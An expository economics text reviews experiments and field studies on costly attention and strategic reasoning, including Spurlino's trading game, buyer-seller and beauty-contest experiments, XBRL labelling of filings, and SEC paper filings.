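Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, had 100 online subjects play a trading game. One player in each pair was Red and the other Blue, and the deal was equally likely to be red or blue. If both players accepted the deal, the player whose colour matched it got 90 points and the other got 10. If either refused, both got 30. To find out the deal's colour, each player looked at a grid of dots and judged whether more were red or blue.

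A deal is worth 50 on average, so two players who can't tell the colours apart should always accept. A player should be more cautious if her opponent can tell them apart well, because he will refuse most of the deals that favour her and accept most of those that hurt her. A player who treats the game as an individual decision will think about her own grid and ignore her opponent's.

Spurlino used an easy grid (100 dots, 8 more of one colour) and a hard one (225 dots, 5 more of one colour). Each subject played 120 rounds, covering every combination of her own grid and her opponent's, and learned no results until the end. The table compares how well people told favourable deals from unfavourable ones with how well their opponents expected them to. The gap is the percentage of favourable deals accepted minus the percentage of unfavourable deals accepted.

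| Player's grid | Colour judged correctly, outside the game | Actual gap | Gap that opponents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 50 points | 26 points |
| Hard | 61% | 15 points | 16 points |

The easy grid made subjects much better at picking deals, so they were taking in what they saw and acting on it. But they behaved almost the same whichever grid the opponent had. Spurlino interprets this with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they reason about each other. In this game, a level-0 player learns nothing about the deal. A level-1 player learns about it but assumes that her opponent is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes that her opponent is at level 1. A statistical grouping put 95 of the 100 subjects in a cluster that behaved like level 0 or 1. An extensive study of other games found between 28% and 71% of players at level 1, depending on the game,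 and Spurlino's subjects did not do unusually badly on a standard test of strategic reasoning.

On average, subjects were right about opponents with the hard grid, but they expected opponents with the easy grid to tell deals apart only about half as well as those opponents actually did. These averages, however, include a large group who thought that opponents accepted both colours about equally often.

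Spurlino then had 40 new subjects play against computer programs and told them exactly what the programs would do. The sharper program accepted 30% of deals of the subject's colour and 80% of the others, like an average person with the easy grid. The other accepted 50% and 65%, like a person with the hard one. A subject who accepted a deal of her own colour therefore gained 18 points on average against the sharper program (a 30% chance of gaining 60) and 30 points against the other. This time subjects adjusted by accepting fewer deals against the sharper program. The prizes had not changed, so low stakes cannot explain why the earlier subjects ignored their human opponents.

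The errors therefore came from failing to work out how much another person would learn. Spurlino cannot tell whether subjects believed that their opponents learned little or were themselves too unsure to use any guess, though he finds the second more plausible. Subjects got no feedback, so they had no chance to correct their errors, as a regular trader might.

### Buyers who know what a seller wants

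People seem to do better when they have to predict what someone wants rather than what he has understood. Spurlino contrasts his result with an experiment by David Almog and Daniel Martin, who had 238 subjects in Hamburg play both sides of a sale. A product was equally likely to be worth 100 or 50 to the buyer, and only the seller knew which. If it was worth 100, the price was always 50. If it was worth 50, the seller chose how often to charge 50 instead of 25. The buyer saw the price and could learn the value by adding twenty numbers. She got 12.5 if she didn't buy.

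The two versions of the game differed only in what the seller got when the buyer refused, which was nothing in one and 20 points in the other. The buyer's payoffs were the same in both versions, so a buyer who ignored the seller's incentives would have behaved identically.

Sellers who had less to lose charged the high price for poor products more often (55% of the time, against 44% in the other version), and buyers expected them to (62% against 51%). Buyers who faced these sellers also looked more carefully. In the later rounds, they wrongly refused 18% of good products at the high price, against 23% in the other version, and wrongly accepted 14% of poor ones, against 18%. The difference for poor products could be due to chance. The combined fall in mistakes, about 5 percentage points, is only weakly significant after allowing for each person making several choices.

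The buyers responded to the seller's strategy, but perhaps more from experience than from foresight. Halfway through, their estimates did not yet differ reliably between the two versions after Almog and Martin controlled for how each buyer had played as a seller. By the end, the buyers had seen high prices more often in one version than in the other.

The result also bears on the cost of attention. Under the entropy cost, a buyer refuses at the same belief whatever her prior, so buyers who start out more suspicious should refuse more good products. But the more suspicious buyers refused fewer, and their choices fit the kind of cost that Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini recommend, which does not vary with the prior.

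Even so, buyers refused too often. When the seller earned nothing from a refusal, about 42% of the products that buyers refused at the high price were good, so accepting them would have brought 21 points on average instead of 12.5. Almog and Martin attribute this to a dislike of unfair offers, which other experimenters have found in bargaining games, and they include a penalty for unfairness when they test the attention costs. The dislike may be real, but they added the penalty after the simpler model had failed, and buyers who trusted their own arithmetic too little would have made the same choices.

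Spurlino also discusses two experiments in which a sender can make a message hard to read. De Clippel and Rozen found that receivers responded well to the sender's incentives. Jin, Luca and Martin found that senders made their disclosures more complex than theory predicts and profited from it, probably because receivers did not infer enough from the complexity. The incentive for a sender with good news to write clearly depends on receivers making that inference.

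### A shared error and a private one

In the beauty contests of Myatt and Wallace, players who want to match each other should prefer a source that everyone understands in the same way. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 144 students in twelve sessions. In each round, two students each had to name a number close to both an unknown number and the other's choice. Clue A had a large error shared by both students and a small private error for each, while clue B had a small shared error and a large private one. The clues were equally good guides to the unknown number, but A was a better guide to the partner's choice.

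For ten rounds, the students got both clues free. The table shows how much weight they gave to each clue in the later free rounds, compared with equilibrium:

| Weight on matching | Clue A: theory | Clue A: actual | Clue B: theory | Clue B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

When matching mattered more, students moved towards A, but not far enough. At a weight of 0.8, their choices fit level-2 reasoning, in which each student assumes that her partner just makes the best guess at the unknown number.

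For the next twenty rounds, the students had to buy their clues. When matching mattered little, they bought both clues 86% of the time at a price of 5 experimental francs each, and 64% of the time at a price of 200. When matching mattered a lot and clues cost 200, they bought only A 77% of the time, which is the choice theory predicts. When matching mattered a lot and clues cost 5, theory predicts that they buy both, because B is worth 32 francs to someone whose partner has both, but they bought A alone about as often as they bought both.

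Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the students' misuse of B. With the payoffs in the experiment, two partners who own both clues and weight them correctly each lose an average of 200 francs because their choices differ from the number and from each other. Two partners who own only A lose 219 each. Two who own both but weight them as the students did lose 331 each, so they would do better without B. When the model uses the students' weights, buying only A is an equilibrium and so is buying both, and the six groups in this version split evenly between the two. The claim that players completely ignore the less clear source therefore holds well when that source is expensive, but only about half the time when it is cheap.

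Poor reading did not cause these errors, because each clue was a number on a screen and the computer supplied the private "misreading". The students also learned what their partner had bought before they chose a number. They still relied too much on B, which was of little use for predicting the partner's choice.

### Buying too much, alone and together

*Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) compared the same task with and without a partner. The 466 subjects, students in Vancouver and San Diego, tried to guess an unknown number over 40 rounds, with feedback after each. In the version with a partner, they also tried to match the partner's choice. Everyone saw a public signal, and each subject could buy a private signal at one of four levels of precision. A signal with a typical error of 10 cost 1 point, and one with a typical error of 2 cost 6.

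In the main version, the public signal had a typical error of only 1, so the cheapest private signal was the best buy. It was the most common choice, but many subjects persistently bought the signal that cost 6. Their median payoff was about 105, compared with 110 for those who bought the cheapest, a gap equal to the difference in price. They bought the more expensive signal just as often alone as with a partner, so their overpaying, like that of the people who bought too many draws from the jar, did not depend on being confused by a partner. They also rarely tried the cheapest signal in the early rounds, so they had little chance to discover that it was enough.

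Subjects who decided alone gave the 6-point signal about the right weight, 0.2. Subjects with a partner and a weight of 0.25 on matching gave it 0.40, though the right weight is about 0.15 if the partner has bought the cheapest signal. This error barely reduced their payoffs, which may be why feedback did not correct it.

Szkup and Trevino then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. Subjects made the same error when they played against a computer they knew played optimally, so doubts about the partner's competence were not the reason. In other sessions, Szkup and Trevino gave each subject the best statistical guess of the partner's private signal. The error disappeared among those who had bought the cheapest signal and shrank among the others, and fewer subjects overbought.

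They conclude that people have trouble working out what others know. The evidence is good but doesn't rule out another explanation. The partner's error averages zero, so the best guess of the partner's signal is also the best guess of the unknown number, and the hint therefore did some of the subjects' ordinary statistics for them too. Subjects could do those statistics nearly correctly when alone, so the partner may have given them too much to think about at once. The sessions with the hint also took place in San Diego and the main ones in Vancouver, although the San Diego subjects who faced the computer made the usual error.

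### Filings that computers can read

The annual report of an American company is free to anyone, but its footnotes mix text and figures in formats that vary from company to company. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered companies to file reports in XBRL, a format that attaches a label to each figure so that software can find and compare it. In the first year, a company had to label each figure in its main statements and label each footnote as a single block. From the second year, it also had to label every number in the footnotes. The largest companies reached that stage in mid-2010, before the rest.

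The rule did not require companies to disclose anything new. But *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to label them, compared with similar companies that did not yet have to. In an earlier draft, *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2012), Blankespoor describes writing a program to count the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports from 4,427 companies. Of these reports, 323 had fully labelled footnotes.

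Her explanation resembles the seller game, in which a lower reading cost led the seller to repair item B more often. A company benefits from disclosure only if someone processes it. Investors may assume the worst if they notice that a figure is missing, but they won't notice if the footnotes are too laborious to compare. Labels make missing figures easier to spot, so omitting one is more likely to hurt the company.

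Differences between companies support this. In the draft, the increase was larger at companies that operated in several industries or had volatile earnings, where the details matter more. It was smaller at companies with many analysts or institutional shareholders, who could already handle the old format. The published article adds that the increase occurred in different kinds of footnotes, which suggests that companies had both regulators and other readers in mind.

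Another possible explanation is that a company has to compare its footnotes item by item with a standard dictionary of labels in order to label them, which could prompt additions regardless of who reads the result. A count of numbers also measures only the quantity of disclosure, and Blankespoor acknowledges that extra numbers can be noise. Her study shows that companies changed what they wrote when processing became easier, but it does not measure how much more anyone read.

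### Filings on paper

Until 2020, the SEC also accepted some filings on paper and did not put them in its online database. Anyone could see them in its public Reading Room, where a private company scanned them and sold the copies to institutional investors. When the SEC closed the room in April 2020 because of the pandemic, it began to publish scans of some paper filings.

Lynch (2023), in *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure*, studied 50,000 of these filings from 2018 to 2021. After the change, share prices reacted markedly to the filings' contents. At the companies concerned, the information gap between better and worse informed investors narrowed, and insiders took less advantage of their position. The insiders' response is strategic because they changed their conduct once others could see more.

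Lynch concludes that investors had missed these filings because of the cost of becoming aware of them, a step that comes before obtaining and interpreting a disclosure. In his view, this cost can keep investors from using a filing even when the benefits of using it far exceed the cost of obtaining and interpreting it.

A price reaction alone is not evidence of a mistake. Blankespoor and colleagues describe learning from a disclosure as an active economic choice for which investors expect compensation. As *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* points out, Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applies to filings too, so share prices can't fully reveal what filings contain. When filings become easier to process, more of their content should reach the price. Lynch's results are harder to explain because the filings seem to have been worth much more than the effort of reading them.

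A rational model can accommodate even this if an investor has to pay to find out whether a company has a filing worth reading. Suppose that one company in a hundred has a paper filing that would be worth 4 to her and would cost 2 to obtain and read. If checking a company for paper filings costs 0.05, she expects to gain only $0.01 \times (4 - 2) = 0.02$ from each check, so she doesn't check, and she misses a gain of 2 whenever a useful filing exists. Once the filings appear in a database that she already watches, checking costs almost nothing and she reads them.

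This explanation is less convincing for a market than for one investor. By the same argument, a valuable filing that few people have read should attract readers until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. There was also a firm that scanned everything and could spread the cost of checking over many clients. If prices still reacted when the scans went online, its clients had not traded enough on the filings to move prices beforehand. They may have had too little money to invest, or have bought the service without watching it closely.

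The explanation also becomes circular if researchers infer the cost of awareness from the fact that people missed something, because the cost can then explain any neglect. They need to measure it separately, or find cases where it changes and the other costs do not. The 2020 change is not quite such a case, because it also spared investors a visit to the Reading Room or the price of a copy. It came at the start of the pandemic, too, when many other things were affecting share prices.

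Some investors may not have known that companies could still file on paper. Every model of processing so far, including the one with the 0.05 checking cost, assumes that the decider knows which signals she might receive and how likely they are. An investor who has never thought of a paper filing cannot assign one a probability. To distinguish her from an investor who knows about paper filings but decides that checking isn't worthwhile, one could tell both that such filings exist, without making them any easier to find. Only the first investor might then start looking, because the second already knew about them.

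### When processing becomes cheaper

Both studies of filings suggest that cheaper processing is good for investors, who got more numbers in one case and better-behaved insiders in the other. Spurlino's model shows how it can also do harm. The table gives the equilibrium of his trading game, apart from the one in which nobody accepts anything, when both players face the entropy cost:

| Cost of attention, λ | Favourable deals accepted | Unfavourable deals accepted | Deals that go through | Each player's payoff after attention costs |
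|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| 30 | 99% | 87% | 86% | 46 |
| 20 | 90% | 47% | 42% | 36 |

If attention costs nothing, no deals go through and each player gets 30. Spurlino compares a high cost of attention to a commitment, because each player can then be sure that the other will not pick only the deals that suit him. The result depends on every deal being worth 100 to the two players together, whatever its colour. Information can only stop deals here, whereas in the seller game a lower cost of reading led to better offers.

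Spurlino's subjects did not play this equilibrium, since they hardly considered each other's grids. The easier grid still reduced trade. Based on the average behaviour he built into his computer programs, about 33% of deals would go through between two people with the hard grid and about 24% between two with the easy one. Seeing one's own interest more clearly is enough to block deals, even between people who do not reason about each other.

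Clearer public information can also reduce private research. When Szkup and Trevino made their public signal more precise, subjects bought less precise private signals, as theory predicts. If a new format or reading tool gives all investors the same accurate picture of a filing, they have less reason to investigate the company themselves. Szkup and Trevino suspect that this problem is smaller in practice than in theory, because their subjects kept buying and using more private information than they should have.

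### What field data cannot separate

A share price may fail to respond to a filing because investors didn't know of it, didn't obtain it, or didn't understand it. Investors may also have understood it fully but expected others to ignore it. Researchers usually can't observe what investors privately learned.

Banerjee and colleagues give the example of Nintendo, whose share price more than doubled after another company released Pokémon Go in July 2016. Nintendo's financial statements indicated that it had neither made nor owned the game, and Banerjee and colleagues think investors ignored the statements. But investors who had read them might also have bought shares, expecting to sell at a higher price to people who had not, so the price alone does not show whether buyers had read the statements.

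Their theory can be partly tested. If investors neglect footnotes because they expect others to, prices should react least to the footnotes of companies whose shareholders include many short-term institutional traders, who care most about the next buyer. If footnotes are simply hard to read, there is no obvious reason for those companies to differ. This comparison is imperfect because short-term traders may also have less time to read. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell some investors how many others had read a filing, without changing the filing, much as Spurlino told his subjects exactly what the computer would do.
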